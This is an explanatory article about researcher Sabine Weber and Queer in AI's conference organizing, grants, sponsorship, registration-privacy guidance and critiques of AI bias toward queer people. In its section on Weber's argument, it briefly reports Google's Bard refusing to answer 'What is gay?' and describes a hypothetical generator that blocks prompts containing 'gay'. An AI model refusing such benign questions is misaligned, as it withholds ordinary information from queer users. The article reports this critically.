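# Sabine Weber and Queer in AI's organizing at machine learning and NLP conferences

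## Sabine Weber's role in Queer in AI

Queer in AI is a volunteer-run international organization of LGBTQIA+ researchers in artificial intelligence. It began with an informal meetup in 2017 at NeurIPS, a major annual machine learning conference. Its volunteers run events at conferences, help queer applicants with the cost of applying to graduate school, and push conferences and publishers to change their rules. Sabine Weber, a language-technology researcher at the University of Bamberg in Germany, is one of its core organizers, the experienced volunteers who help steer the group.

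Weber studied computer engineering at TU Berlin and Slavic languages at Humboldt University, then took a doctorate in computer science at the University of Edinburgh. Their doctoral work in natural language processing (NLP), the computer processing of human language, focused on entailment, which involves getting a program to recognize, in more than one language, that one statement follows from another. According to the University of Bamberg's *Dr. Sabine Weber* page, they are now a postdoctoral researcher working on multilingual models and on robustness, a model's ability to keep working when the kind of text changes.

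Queer in AI organizes at conferences because careers in this field depend on them. In most sciences, researchers publish in journals and go to conferences to discuss their results. In machine learning and NLP, they usually publish through the conferences themselves. Reviewers accept or reject full papers, and accepted papers count towards doctorates and jobs. All thirteen papers on Weber's Bamberg page appeared in conference or workshop proceedings. Researchers who can't afford to attend, or don't feel safe attending, are therefore at a disadvantage in their careers. The big machine learning conferences are NeurIPS and ICML. In NLP, the main organization is the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which holds an annual conference of the same name and oversees several others, including NAACL and EMNLP.

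Queer in AI holds socials and affinity workshops at these meetings. Socials are informal gatherings without a research programme, while affinity workshops are run by and for an under-represented group and have talks, panels and posters. The organizers of NAACL (2022) announced their affinity workshops as the first at any ACL-family conference. Much of the group's work with publishers concerns deadnaming, which means referring to a person, often a transgender person, by a former name without their consent. In research this happens when someone cites an old paper under the author's former name, which can out the author to every reader.

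### What the record shows, and from when

The earliest dated event that names Weber is from November 2020, when Queer in AI (2020) ran three online socials at EMNLP, spread across time zones, and listed Weber among six organizers. The announcement for the group's ACL social that July lists three organizers, not including Weber (Queer in AI, 2020). The documents therefore support reading "long-time organizer" as about six years, starting three years after the first meetup. Weber may well have helped earlier. For privacy reasons, the group keeps few lists of who came to its events, so the lack of records naming Weber before 2020 is weak evidence that Weber wasn't involved.

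Weber hosted a social at COLING, another NLP conference, on 8 December 2020, as Queer in AI (2020) had announced. In April 2021, Weber and Emi Baylor hosted two more at EACL, the ACL's European conference, where Queer in AI also started a buddy program for people new to NLP conferences or to queer spaces (Queer in AI, 2021).

Weber's role is best documented for June 2021, with evidence from a conference, NAACL, as well as from Queer in AI. NAACL's *Attendee’s Guide to Affinity Groups in NLP* (2021) lists Weber as "Core Organizer of Queer in NLP", alongside William Agnew, a co-founder of Queer in AI. NAACL's *Social Programs* (2021) lists Weber as both chair and moderator of a panel on inclusivity in conferences, held on 7 June with speakers from several affinity groups. The published plan for the hour covered practical matters, including tiered prices, payment options and how organizers communicate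 deadlines (NAACL, 2021). According to Queer in AI, Weber was also one of the conference's Social Chairs, which would mean they helped organize the conference as well as the group.

By August, Queer in AI (2021) listed Weber as a contact person for ACL socials that two other volunteers hosted. In November, the group published recommendations to conference organizers in Pranav, Bleile and colleagues' *How to Make Virtual Conferences Queer-Friendly*, with Weber as one of seven core authors. Weber also gave a seminar about Queer in AI for the Edinburgh University Staff Pride Network. It is undated but belongs to these years, since Weber was a doctoral student at the time.

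From 2023 on, Weber's recorded work includes more public argument. They published a blog post about ChatGPT in April 2023, and in June 2024 they were the guest on *Silicon Valley’s “Gay-I” problem*, an episode of the business podcast of the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail. In May 2025, Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, published Weber's opinion article *Can We Build AI That Does Not Harm Queer People?*. That same month Weber was one of nine chairs of the Queer in AI (2025) workshop at NAACL. They were also first author of *Queer NLP* (Weber, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on queer people and language technology. Bamberg still describes them as a core organizer.

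### A group without officers

Queer in AI had a president and officers for its first two years. In *Queer In AI*, a case study of their own work, the group's organizers give three reasons for abandoning that structure (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023). They thought queer people differ too much among themselves for any one person or committee to represent them. They were also concerned about safety, because prominent queer activists often face targeted harassment. Finally, the volunteers were short of time and recognition. In a survey of organizers, 70% named lack of time as a difficulty, and only a quarter had received any recognition for the work from a boss or academic advisor.

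The group now organizes mainly over Slack. Volunteers plan events in the same channel where members introduce themselves and talk about their pets, and anyone in the workspace can read along and take on a task. Junior or new members often lead events with a more experienced mentor. When the case study appeared, the group had about 870 members in more than 47 countries. Only four of its 49 active channels were private, and those were for matters involving personal information.

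Queer in AI is very open by the standards of most organizations, but of the more than 133,000 messages its members had exchanged, only somewhat more than 25,000 were in public channels. Many of the rest were presumably private chat unrelated to the group's decisions, but nobody outside those conversations can tell.

Ovalle and colleagues admit that decentralizing did not remove rank either. There are two layers above ordinary volunteers. Core organizers have been active throughout the preceding year and share "considerable power" over where the group's projects go. Diversity, equity and inclusion admins are core organizers whom the group pays as contractors to do more of the administration. Two of them cost $33,220 in 2022, a third of that year's spending. These organizers deliberate on decisions that have to stay closed because they involve personal data. Newcomers, especially those who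 find unstructured social networks hard to read, may not see who decides what.

The group's remedies are to limit its paid admins to one fixed year and to admit active volunteers to the core each year. The first seems weaker because core organizers can still stay on. Weber, for example, was already listed as a core organizer around 2022 and still holds the role. This continuity helps preserve practical knowledge, such as how the last workshop got its captions. But it also lets influence build up among people who were not elected and are harder to identify than a president would be. Ovalle and colleagues reasonably call this tension an open problem.

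### How far the figures can be trusted

Most of the numbers about Queer in AI come from that same case study, whose authors were assessing their own work. They are more candid about failures than most organizations would be, but no outside evaluator checked the successes they report.

The survey behind many of the figures has a more specific weakness because people chose whether to answer it. Organizers sent it to members over Slack and to everyone who came to a social or workshop, and linked to it at the top of the group's website. It drew 252 responses in 2021–22. Nobody knows how many queer researchers work in AI, so organizers had no list to sample from. In the best-known result, 77% of respondents named a lack of community as an obstacle on their way into AI, and 74% named a lack of role models. Self-selection affects this result most clearly, since people join a community group partly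 because they lack a community. The percentages describe the people Queer in AI reaches, not queer researchers in general. The survey also misses people who left the field before they heard of the group.

Every question was optional, so at most 252 people answered any given question, and often fewer did. The published percentages for a dozen kinds of hostile incident in 2021, from jokes to stalking, all correspond to whole numbers of people if the denominator is 140. The survey still has value, because the US National Science Foundation was not collecting data on scientists' sexual orientation at the time. A self-selected sample of 252 can show that a problem exists and roughly what it looks like, but not how common it is.

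The case study's byline begins with "Organizers of QueerInAI", a label that may include Weber, but Weber is not among the roughly fifty people listed after it. Weber's name appears only in the bibliography, as a co-author of the conference guide. The scholarships, policy changes and attendance figures in the paper are the group's results. Weber can be credited by name only with the socials they hosted, the panel they moderated, a share in the guide and the 2025 workshop, and the public argument they have made for the group's work.

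### Weber's argument

That argument starts with the fact that a machine learning model picks up statistical patterns from large amounts of data and does best on what it has seen most. Queer people are a minority (10 to 20%, Weber says on the podcast, depending on the statistics), so they will be a small part of any dataset that mirrors society. Much of the data about them is also hostile or pornographic. Word filters that treat "gay" as an obscenity then remove some of the friendly material, and web scrapers tend to miss small queer sites that few others link to.

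Weber illustrated the result with a test. They asked ChatGPT for a story about Thomas, who is straight, and one about Thomas, who is queer, and collected 10 to 20 answers to each prompt. Straight Thomas sailed a boat, adopted a dog or learned the guitar, and his sexuality never came up. In every story about queer Thomas, he grew up in a small town, realized he was queer, faced rejection, won the town over and ended up happy with a partner.

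This is weak evidence because it comes from one name, one chatbot and a handful of stories, read only by the person with the hypothesis. It also concerns ChatGPT as it was by mid-2024 and can't be applied to the models of late 2026. The design is better than it looks, though, because both prompts mention sexuality, so the mention alone can't explain why only one led to a story about it. A plausible explanation is that human authors seldom write "who is straight", and that when they write "who is queer", it usually matters to the plot. That would support Weber's point, since the model would be reproducing a habit in its training data.

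Weber's account of slurs is less convincing. On the podcast they suggested that if 80% of the uses of "gay" in the training data are insults, the model will adopt the majority use. That fits a simple classifier that gives each word a fixed score, but a large language model processes words in context and can learn both uses. Such a model may still have the bias Weber describes, though the majority use wouldn't determine how it treats every instance of the word.

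The Communications of the ACM article then discusses possible fixes through the example of an invented company, ExampleCorp, whose image generator produces homophobic caricatures in the weeks before pride month. The developers first block every prompt that contains "gay" or "lesbian". They then delete the offensive training images, which leaves so few pictures of queer people that quality drops. Finally, they buy stock photos and pay workers to label them, and the model gets somewhat better, but too late to save the company's reputation. Weber ties the generator's behaviour to published research and points out that Google's Bard for a time refused to answer "What is gay?" while treating the same question about "straight" as harmless. Weber similarly argues that alignment training, the later stage in which developers steer a chatbot away from unwanted outputs, works against the harmful examples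 but leaves them in the data.

Ovalle and colleagues warn that collecting more data on queer people to make up for scarce data exposes them to privacy risks and even violence. Weber shares this concern about facial recognition. They told the podcast that airport passport gates stopped working for a trans friend once she began hormone therapy. A better-trained system might let her through, but Weber thinks neither companies nor governments should hold large stores of data on people's faces, names and movements, because a far-right party could come to control that data. On this view, better representation is good only if the system should exist in the first place.

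Weber considers a diverse workforce "absolutely essential" because a product for many kinds of people needs developers who can anticipate what those people need. At ExampleCorp, several developers believe that more queer colleagues would have caught the caricatures earlier. Managers discover that they have mostly hired straight white men from their own university, and they start advertising jobs through Queer in AI and similar groups. A later project, a subtitle translator, goes better. Its team consults researchers on gender-fair translation and lets viewers choose how the program renders English gender-neutral pronouns in languages that have no settled equivalent.

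But Weber said on the podcast that being queer and a programmer is no "magic bullet". Queer staff are a minority in almost any company and can only do what its structure allows. In the article, for example, two of the developers propose that clients hire queer models for their pride advertising instead of using generated pictures. Weber expects a company to reject any such idea that threatens its profits. Queer people paid to audit a system still have no power to veto it.

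Weber's preferred alternative is technology that the affected community owns. Their favourite example is the Zizi Show, an online cabaret that London drag artists made when the pandemic closed their venues. The performers supplied the recordings and controlled the project from the start. This model is attractive for an art project, but neither the podcast nor the article discusses whether it could work for something on the scale of a commercial chatbot.

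## Workshops, socials and money for applicants

### How volunteers put on an event

A Queer in AI event usually starts with a few members who were already going to a conference. They don't need organizing experience, but they must persuade the conference to give them a slot. For its December 2026 meeting, NeurIPS asked affinity groups to send a proposal and a signed agreement to follow its guidelines by 28 June. ICML's *Call for Socials and Mentoring Forums* required each social at the July 2026 conference in Seoul to have two lead organizers who would attend in person. Organizers got no free registration, and any food had to come from the venue's caterers. A student volunteering to host a two-hour social might have to pay for a flight and a conference ticket.

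The volunteers ask on Slack for topics and speakers. This has brought in subjects that the main conferences rarely cover, such as a discussion of queerness, caste and AI at NeurIPS 2021. The volunteers then work with the group's paid admins and the members who handle its money to arrange equipment, refreshments, publicity and scholarships for attendees. According to Ovalle and colleagues, Queer in AI provides live captions at all its events, online and in person. It also pays its speakers, spending $20,000 on them in 2021 and $14,500 in 2022.

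The NAACL workshop in July 2022 was a typical full-day event, held in person and online. It began with a two-hour poster session and an introduction to the group. There were two panels, one on how language technology represents non-binary people and one on the use of gender as a variable in NLP research. Authors had half an hour to present papers, and sponsors had half an hour for short talks and 45 minutes for a social with attendees.

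Queer in AI has considered privacy in its arrangements since its first workshop, at NeurIPS 2018 in Montreal. It offered an anonymous mailing list for updates, and held the workshop in a hotel across the street from the convention centre and a mixer at a venue two blocks away. At ICML 2021, it banned recordings and screenshots and told participants to keep each other's identities confidential. Anyone who faced harassment could contact the conference's hotline or the group's own safety team. The group publishes recordings of talks and panels on YouTube, so the ban presumably protects the audience more than the speakers. Most events don't require sign-up, and when one does, organizers delete the names immediately afterwards.

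These rules make sense for people who are not out at work or at home. In the group's 2021 survey, fewer than half of respondents were completely out to their peers. Because of the rules, Queer in AI can only estimate its total attendance, at "hundreds of participants".

### How many events, and where

Between 2017 and 2022, the group held 13 workshops and 35 socials. The number of socials rose from five in 2019 to eleven in 2020, when most conferences moved online and socials no longer needed a room. The number of workshops grew more slowly, from one in 2018 to five in 2022. The count of socials is probably too low, because Ovalle and colleagues seem to count conferences instead of individual socials. For example, their list includes EMNLP 2020 once, although the group ran three socials there.

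The workshops at NeurIPS have continued. In December 2024, the programme included a full day with a talk on designing technology for gender transition and panels on queer storytelling and data governance. NeurIPS scheduled another full day in San Diego for 4 December 2025, which opened with a half-hour *Introduction to Queer in AI*. NeurIPS (2025) also announced a joint event in Mexico City with groups for Latinx researchers and for women. Sarthak Arora, a co-author of the group's case study, organized the San Diego day with Franziska Sofia Hafner and was also one of the conference's three affinity chairs, so the group had an organizer who knew how the conference works from the inside.

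The call for socials at ICML 2026 gave Queer in AI as an example of an affinity group that might hold one, but none of the twelve socials that the conference announced was the group's. ICML also didn't list the group among its affinity events, which included workshops for women, Muslims, Latinx researchers and researchers from developing economies. Queer in AI may not have applied, or may not have had two people who could get to Seoul. It may also have met unofficially, as it sometimes does near a venue when registration is very expensive, and advertised only to its own members and followers.

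Some of Queer in AI's recent work takes place under other names. Members of the group helped develop *Common Ground*, a session at the June 2026 meeting in Montreal of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Weber was one of the session's 15 organizers, all of whom also led discussions. Small groups worked through scenarios in which algorithms harm LGBTQ people, for example through content moderation, and compared ways for communities to resist. The organizers planned to turn the results into a public collection of strategies and a position paper.

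### Do the workshops make people feel welcome?

Queer in AI asked people to rate, from one to five, how welcome they felt at AI conferences and at its own workshops. Conferences averaged 3.38 and the workshops 4.16, and about 47% of queer attendees gave the workshops the top score.

The ratings don't show whether the workshops caused the difference of 0.78. People who expected to dislike a workshop could stay away, and those who had a bad time had less reason to answer the group's survey later. Many of those who rated conferences may never have attended a workshop, so the two averages may come from different groups of people. A small event for people with something in common also tends to feel friendlier than a meeting of thousands, whoever organizes it.

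Even if the same people gave both ratings, the result would only show that they preferred the workshop. The rest of the conference could still be as unwelcoming as before. A better test would be to ask the same people about the main conference in years with and without a Queer in AI event. The existing ratings do make it unlikely that the workshops are failing the people who attend them.

### The 2025 workshop and the research it published

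The Queer in AI workshop at NAACL in May 2025 was the group's first at an ACL conference to offer archival publication, which places a paper in the permanent record and counts it as finished. Weber co-chaired the workshop, which accepted five archival and three non-archival papers. The archival papers appeared in the Queer in AI proceedings in the ACL Anthology, the association's free online library. Weber is not one of the volume's eight editors, and public records don't distinguish Weber's work on the workshop from that of the other chairs.

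Authors who didn't want an archival paper could send unfinished research, art, poetry, music or TikToks. Queer in AI accepted these non-archival submissions in any language and offered mentoring to first-time authors. Keeping both tracks was sensible. A doctoral student may need a publication to justify the trip, but a paper in the proceedings permanently links its author's name to a queer workshop. That could be dangerous for someone who later works in a country that persecutes queer people. Someone with an early draft may also prefer to save the finished version for a larger venue.

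Eight papers is a small programme, but the field is growing. In their February 2026 survey, Weber and colleagues cite the rising number of articles and this first archival workshop as signs of that growth. They reviewed research on the particular ways language technology affects queer people and left out the much larger literature on bias in general.

They found that most of the papers focus on English. Most also ignore intersectionality, or how disadvantages such as racism and homophobia combine, and leave out the people the technology affects. A test for homophobic output could satisfy its designers and still miss insults aimed at queer people in Turkish or at Black trans women.

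A workshop can help with some of this. Its organizers can invite speakers from outside universities, and mentoring may bring in authors who would otherwise not submit. The language problem is harder because all of Queer in AI's own activities require English. Its meeting times also suit Europe and America better than much of Asia. In 2025 the organizers welcomed other languages in the call's description of the non-archival track, which gives authors less career credit.

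### Paying for graduate applications

The group also tries to help people before they reach their first conference. Applying to graduate school can cost over $1,000. Universities in North America and parts of Europe charge about $50 to $150 per application, and applicants often pay to take the GRE, a standardized admissions test, and to send scores and transcripts. Applicants from abroad may also have to pay for an English test, translations and an official check of their earlier degrees. Ovalle and colleagues note that the GRE costs three times the average monthly salary in Ethiopia. Queer applicants may have to cover these costs without help from their families.

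Queer in AI runs its aid programme with its parent organization, oSTEM, which supports LGBTQ+ people in science and engineering. Through the *2023 oSTEM/Queer in AI Grad App Scholarship Application*, applicants from any country could request up to $750 for application or test fees for a master's, doctoral or medical degree. Volunteers reviewed the forms about a week after each of the two deadlines, in November and February, so that the money could arrive in time. The programme also aims to put applicants in touch with senior queer scientists who can comment on their application materials. Afterwards, the group asks recipients for feedback and invites them to volunteer.

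Organizers deliberately don't try to decide who is "deserving" of aid, and they ask for little proof. Recipients' problems with university fee waivers may explain why. Of those who later answered a survey, 67% reported a lack of waivers, 14% had been unable to produce the required documents, and 10% feared that applying would out them. Someone whose parents have cut them off may struggle to document the family's income, and explaining the missing documents may be even harder.

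Without strict checks, some money will go to people who could have paid for themselves. With small grants this seems acceptable, since such checks would use up volunteers' time and discourage some of the people in most need. But the budget is limited, and in 2021 Queer in AI's *Graduate School Application Programs* closed when the money ran out. That favours people who hear about the aid early, who are likely to be better connected. Reviewing applications in batches after a fixed deadline, as in 2023, should reduce this advantage.

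| Academic year | Maximum grant | Recipients | Total paid | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | $750 | 31 | $16,689 | $538 |
| 2021–22 | $1,250 | 81 | $70,607 | $872 |
| 2022–23 (incomplete) | $1,250 | 48 | $40,476 | $843 |

Over the three years, 160 people received $127,772, or about $799 each. The vast majority of those who gave feedback said the money let them apply to more programmes, around six more on average. If that holds for all recipients, the group spent roughly $133 per extra application, which is plausible given the fees. In the same survey, 56% said the aid let them take admissions tests, and 40% said it kept them from having to skip buying groceries or paying bills.

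However, only 46 of the 160 recipients answered the survey, and those who were grateful or had got into a programme may have been more likely to reply. Ovalle and colleagues don't compare recipients with applicants who got no aid, and don't report how many recipients won a place. The survey is decent evidence that the grants relieved immediate hardship, but it is still unclear whether they brought more queer people into graduate school.

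The grant money ends up with universities and testing companies. The group's organizers acknowledge that they are supporting rich institutions and a testing industry they would like to see lose its role in admissions. They have used their survey data to argue that departments should drop both the GRE and application fees, and they mention a European doctoral programme, ELLIS, that requires neither. If the group refused to pay, the applicants would bear the consequences, while a few dozen missing applications a year would hardly affect a large university. The group therefore seems right to pay the fees while arguing against them.

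The programme's current status is unclear, including whether it held a round in 2025–26. The most recent dated call appears to be for 2023–24, when the maximum had fallen back to $750. oSTEM requests donations to the programme on its *Grad School Application Funding* page, which gives no date or amounts.

### Getting the money to people

Only one Queer in AI organizer can send money by PayPal. oSTEM imposes this limit for security, and its chief executive has to make every wire transfer and credit card payment. PayPal works badly in China, India, many African countries and parts of South America, so recipients there often depend on wire transfers, which are slower and need more paperwork. Of the 46 aid recipients who answered the feedback survey, 19 were from Asia and five from Africa. The payment system therefore causes the most trouble in places the programme is meant to help. Payments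 abroad also set off false fraud alerts, and speakers paid above a certain amount have to deal with US tax rules.

Travel money is scarcer than aid for applicants. When a conference refuses to help fund queer attendees, Queer in AI offers its own travel grants, registration waivers and reimbursements. In 2022 it spent $6,941 on travel, accommodation and registration, enough for only a handful of long trips. Among members who had missed conferences for lack of funding, 88% were people of colour, Indigenous, transgender, neurodivergent or disabled. Those categories together probably cover a large share of the membership, so the figure is less striking than it looks. It still suggests that a few thousand dollars can't make conferences accessible to everyone the group wants to reach.

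This administrative work falls on people with other jobs or degrees to finish. Former organizers have described exhaustion and anxiety, and some fell behind in their own lives while doing the group's work. Ovalle and colleagues partly blame the group's loose structure and say the strain is worst for disabled and neurodivergent members. The organizers planned structured training in finance, sponsorship and workshops, which could spread the work more widely but wouldn't remove the PayPal bottleneck.

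### Who pays for it

In its first two years, Queer in AI spent about four-fifths of its money on venues. When conferences went online, that expense almost disappeared, and the group could afford speakers' fees and graduate aid. By 2022, aid for applicants was the largest expense, at $40,435, followed by pay for the two admins. Venues cost $8,198, and $5,000 went to small emergency grants for queer people. Ovalle and colleagues give total spending as $100,658, but the items in their accounts add up to $108,351, and they don't explain the difference.

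Companies gave $78,000 of the roughly $107,000 the group received that year. Microsoft, Apple and the AI laboratory DeepMind gave $20,000 each, the investment firm D. E. Shaw gave $15,000, and Netflix gave $3,000. Individual donors gave $13,711, oSTEM gave $10,000, and a grant provided $5,000. Without the companies' money, that year's new income would not have covered the graduate aid. Many members are students who can't give much, and public research funders often leave queer people out of their diversity programmes.

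In return, sponsors can recruit at events, give short talks and see the résumés of members who agree to share them. The case study expresses unease about this and accuses some of the group's large technology sponsors of complicity in oppression. It says the group has turned down many sponsors on ethical grounds. In the best-known case, Queer in AI and Black in AI, a similar group for Black researchers, jointly decided in 2021 to stop taking money from Google, which cost Queer in AI $20,000 a year.

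The decision involved a real sacrifice, but the group still accepted money from DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google. DeepMind gave $20,000 in 2021 and again in 2022. The group may have had good reasons to treat the two differently, since DeepMind had its own management and staff. Still, a sponsor policy that treats parts of the same company differently is hard to defend on principle.

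In 2024 Weber warned that when companies look for savings, funding of this kind is among the first things they cut. The accounts offer limited support for that. Corporate sponsorship fell from $107,500 in 2020 to $97,500 in 2021 and $78,000 in 2022, but the group had chosen to give up Google's share. Excluding Google, sponsorship rose by $10,000 in 2021, then fell by $19,500 in 2022, when Nvidia, Intel, Capital One and the software company Rasa no longer appeared among the sponsors. The accounts don't include the reasons for their absence.

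Comparable figures for the years since 2022 don't seem to be public, so it's unclear whether Weber's warning came true for Queer in AI. The lower maximum for graduate aid in 2023 could reflect a shortage of money or a decision to give smaller grants to more people. The group had some protection against a sudden loss of sponsors, since it entered 2022 with $174,021 in reserve, enough for about 19 months at that year's rate of spending.

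## Conference registration, safety, accessibility and travel

Queer in AI also tries to change how conferences treat attendees. Its organizers noticed several problems when conferences moved online in 2020. According to Ovalle and colleagues, registration platforms required legal names, which could lead to deadnaming. Conferences rarely encouraged people to show their pronouns, and some platforms couldn't display them. Chat software blocked words such as "queer" and "lesbian".

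Much of this was probably carelessness. Chat platforms often came with a default list of blocked words, which some organizers may never have read.

Queer in AI first raised these problems with individual conferences, then collected its advice in the 2021 conference guide. There is no public record of which parts Weber wrote. Other affinity groups commented on drafts, and volunteers have since translated the guide into 17 languages.

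Pranav and colleagues based some of the advice on a survey with 129 responses. Cisgender respondents rated their satisfaction with the gender questions on registration forms at 3.75 on a five-point scale. The other respondents, only about 40 people, averaged 2.69, and 92% of them would rather state their pronouns than their gender.

### What an organizer should ask, and what to leave out

The guide's basic rule is to collect only the information the conference needs. The table compares a typical older form with one that follows the guide, using the example of Maya, an invented attendee. She is a trans woman whose passport still has her former name.

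| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Requires a "full legal name", which then appears on the badge and in chat | Asks for the name Maya uses at work, which she can edit later |
| Legal name | No separate question | Appears only if Maya needs a visa letter or a reimbursement |
| Pronouns | No question | Optional; allows several answers, "I don't use pronouns" or "Prefer not to say" |
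| Badge | No choice | Shows the same pronouns, different ones or none |
| Gender | Requires "male" or "female" | Optional; allows several answers and explains the purpose |

The first form outs Maya to everyone who reads her badge. With the second, only the staff who prepare her visa letter see her former name. The separate badge question lets people who are out to friends but not to colleagues answer honestly and keep their pronouns off the badge.

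In the guide's model wording, the conference promises to use pronoun data only for statistics and to keep it separate from personal details. But in the next question it offers to print the same pronouns on the badge, which requires knowing whose they are. An organizer who copied both questions would break the promise by printing the badges. It would be simpler to ask only which pronouns to display, and to take any statistics from the gender question. Pranav and colleagues themselves warn against treating pronouns as a substitute for gender.

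The guide recommends telling people why the conference wants their gender data, removing anything that identifies them and storing only totals. Even totals can identify someone at a small meeting, for example if only one professor ticks "questioning". In their statistics, Ovalle and colleagues withhold the exact number for any category with three or fewer people. The guide would be better with a similar rule.

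Organizers should also read the chat platform's list of blocked words before the conference starts. They should hide the member list of any queer channel, because a visible list outs people who join to everyone else on the platform.

The guide recommends finding queer speakers by asking affinity groups, searching hashtags and using directories of under-represented researchers. It also recommends paying speakers according to the work involved, regardless of their seniority or the prestige of the session. A doctoral student and a famous professor who each prepare an hour-long talk would get the same fee.

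### Enforcing a code of conduct

Pranav and colleagues want conferences to put their code of conduct on the website and repeat it at plenary sessions, along with instructions for reporting a violation. They recommend a committee that handles reports at any hour and keeps working after the conference ends. They also suggest a follow-up survey that asks about attendees' experiences without using the term "code of conduct", because some people may not connect the term with what happened to them.

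Queer in AI's *Code of Conduct*, last edited in September 2021, bans deliberate misgendering, deadnaming and outing, as well as more common kinds of harassment. A person can report an incident to the safety team, any organizer or oSTEM. The team confirms receipt, asks the person what outcome they want, and then contacts the accused. Responses range from a warning, with a chance to apologize, to bans from events or Slack. In the worst cases, the team may name the accused publicly or alert the major AI conferences.

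The code also covers past behaviour and behaviour outside the group, which is sensible in a field where the same people keep meeting at conferences. However, it sets no deadline for a decision and describes no appeal process. The safety team can discard reports it believes were made in bad faith. Team members named in a report must step aside, but a small volunteer group still has a lot of discretion over accusations that could damage someone's career.

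In the group's 2021 survey, 67% of respondents reported at least one safety incident that year. The most common were jokes and innuendo (47.9%), deliberate exclusion (43.6%) and being singled out as the authority on queer matters (42.1%). Nearly a quarter of respondents had feared for their physical safety, as had 37.3% of those living in countries that are not safe for queer people (consistent with 19 people out of 51).

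Not all of these incidents happened at conferences. They include hostile workplaces and low performance evaluations, so the 67% doesn't measure conference safety. In answer to two questions about mental health at conferences, 29.5% said conferences made their mental health problems worse, and 16.8% said they had had a mental health crisis at one. The survey didn't establish how much of this came from hostility and how much from travel, crowds or the pressure of presenting.

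### Which changes can the group claim?

Ovalle and colleagues write that Queer in AI helped ICML, NeurIPS, NAACL and EMNLP "extensively revise" their registration forms and diversity surveys, and worked with the conferences' technical and logistics teams to protect the privacy of queer speakers and participants. Some of this took a lot of effort because of bureaucratic inertia and lack of concern, and the group sometimes threatened to withdraw its events.

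Such a threat puts some pressure on organizers who advertise their conference's diversity programme, since they would have to explain the missing event. But carrying it out would mostly hurt the queer attendees who wanted the event. The case study doesn't identify the conferences that received threats or describe what they changed in response.

The evidence for the revised forms is also thin. Ovalle and colleagues cite only the conferences' home pages and don't reproduce any form from before or after. The ICML (2022) page for that year's Queer in AI workshop mentions making online and hybrid conferences more inclusive, but doesn't mention any change to ICML's registration. NAACL's own 2022 diversity survey had optional sections on accessibility, childcare and finances, which fits the guide's advice to make personal questions optional but doesn't show where NAACL got the idea. The group's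 claim is plausible because its members dealt directly with these conferences, but these public pages don't confirm it.

Ovalle and colleagues also admit that the guide has had "relatively modest adoption". Both statements can be true if conferences fixed particular problems when volunteers complained but didn't adopt the guide as a whole. Conference committees also change from year to year, so a new one may repeat a mistake that the previous one had corrected.

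The best outside evidence of influence is in ACL's *Diversity and Inclusion Chair Handbook*, written for the volunteers who run diversity programmes at its conferences. It recommends a guide "compiled by Sabine Weber" as an excellent additional resource. This may be the 2021 guide, though that had six other core authors, or it may be a separate document. ACL's own task list includes checking for gender-neutral bathrooms and agreeing on the registration questions, but it doesn't mention pronouns or legal names. It does warn against printing dietary needs on badges because "halal" could reveal someone's religion, which is the same principle behind the guide's advice on badges.

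Maria Ryskina, one of the four chairs named in the handbook, also co-wrote Queer in AI's case study, so the recommendation is less independent than it appears. The overlap suggests that the group's ideas may spread through members who help run the conferences.

The guide also seems to have drawn interest outside AI. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network that works on internet rights, includes it in *Resources, tools and our bucket reading list* among other material on running online meetings, though this doesn't show that anyone followed the advice.

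### Captions, disability and the price of attending

Besides captioning its own events, Queer in AI obtains equipment to make venues accessible, partly because some conferences support disabled people poorly. Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that the group's guide lacks detailed recommendations on accessibility and that the group needs to work with people who have a wider range of disabilities. The guide also describes its accessibility resources as unfinished.

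ACL's handbook covers wheelchair rental, sign language interpretation and quiet rooms, and includes a reminder for chairs to put up signs explaining that quiet rooms are for rest, not work. If an attendee requests captions, ACL considers itself legally obliged to provide them for the sessions that person chooses. It usually pays for them from the diversity budget, which also funds travel and registration grants, so captioning more sessions may leave less money for those grants.

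The guide recommends that conferences pay for registration and for whatever else someone needs to take part, such as internet access, caregiving or a VPN to get around national internet restrictions. EACL offered subsidies for all of these and for travel in 2026, and NAACL offered similar help in 2022. These programmes closely match Queer in AI's requests, but other affinity groups and disabled researchers wanted much the same things, and online attendance made some of the needs obvious. Neither conference's call for applications credits Queer in AI or Weber.

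According to the announcement of Weber's NAACL 2021 panel, *Inclusivity in Conferences*, high prices and inaccessible platforms had kept old barriers in place at online meetings. Anyone could watch the panel for free on YouTube, without registering for the conference.

Ovalle and colleagues report that many other conference organizers refused to engage when Queer in AI asked them to spend diversity funds on queer scientists' attendance. They describe the fees at AAAI 2023, a large general AI conference, as exorbitant, and say its organizers made little effort to provide waivers. Queer in AI responded by holding an unofficial social near the venue. People could attend it without a conference badge, but they still needed one for the talks.

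Conference organizers also have costs to cover. ACL (2026) said that food and drink alone could exceed $800 per person at its 2026 conference, and that it deliberately subsidized students and academics. In EMNLP's *On increasing diversity and equity in our \*CL conferences*, notes from a 2022 meeting with affinity groups, the organizers reported having too little money to support members at ACL, NAACL or EMNLP that year.

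Weber has since dealt with the same shortage as one of six diversity chairs for EACL 2026 in Rabat, Morocco. *Reflections on the EACL 2026 D&I Grants* (Baez Santamaría, Claus et al., 2026) reports roughly 240 applications and 26 final recipients, or about one in nine. The budget was larger than in 2024, but demand had grown faster. Some people turned down a grant, mainly because it wouldn't cover enough of their costs. Those who accepted had to pay first and claim the money back.

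The chairs also warned that applications with vague explanations of need would probably fail. Queer in AI's own aid programme is much less demanding, but the EACL committee had nine applicants for every grant and had to rank them somehow. All six chairs share responsibility for the policy, so it is weak evidence of Weber's own preferences. Still, it shows that a conference can fall well short of the guide's advice on funding even with one of the guide's authors on the committee.

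### The dispute over Abu Dhabi

Location was a bigger problem than cost at EMNLP 2022, which met in Abu Dhabi in the United Arab Emirates. In its announcement, *EMNLP 2022 will be held December 7-11 in Abu Dhabi*, ACL promised a hybrid conference in one of the world's safest cities and described the local culture as one of tolerance and privacy in which "many lifestyles thrive".

EMNLP then published *LGBTQ+ Visitor Considerations*, with advice from a gay Arab-American man who had lived in the country with his partner for almost a decade. He wrote that residents generally respect what people do in private, and that hotels expect any unmarried couple to book separate beds. He said no federal law specifically addressed LGBTQ+ people. However, the penal code allowed up to a year in prison for a man who "disguises as a woman" or enters a place reserved for women. Abu Dhabi and Dubai had further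 prohibitions, which he said the authorities almost never used.

His advice to transgender people was much less reassuring. Border officials could refuse entry to anyone whose appearance didn't match their documents, so he recommended that those without updated documents attend online. He called this "grossly unfair".

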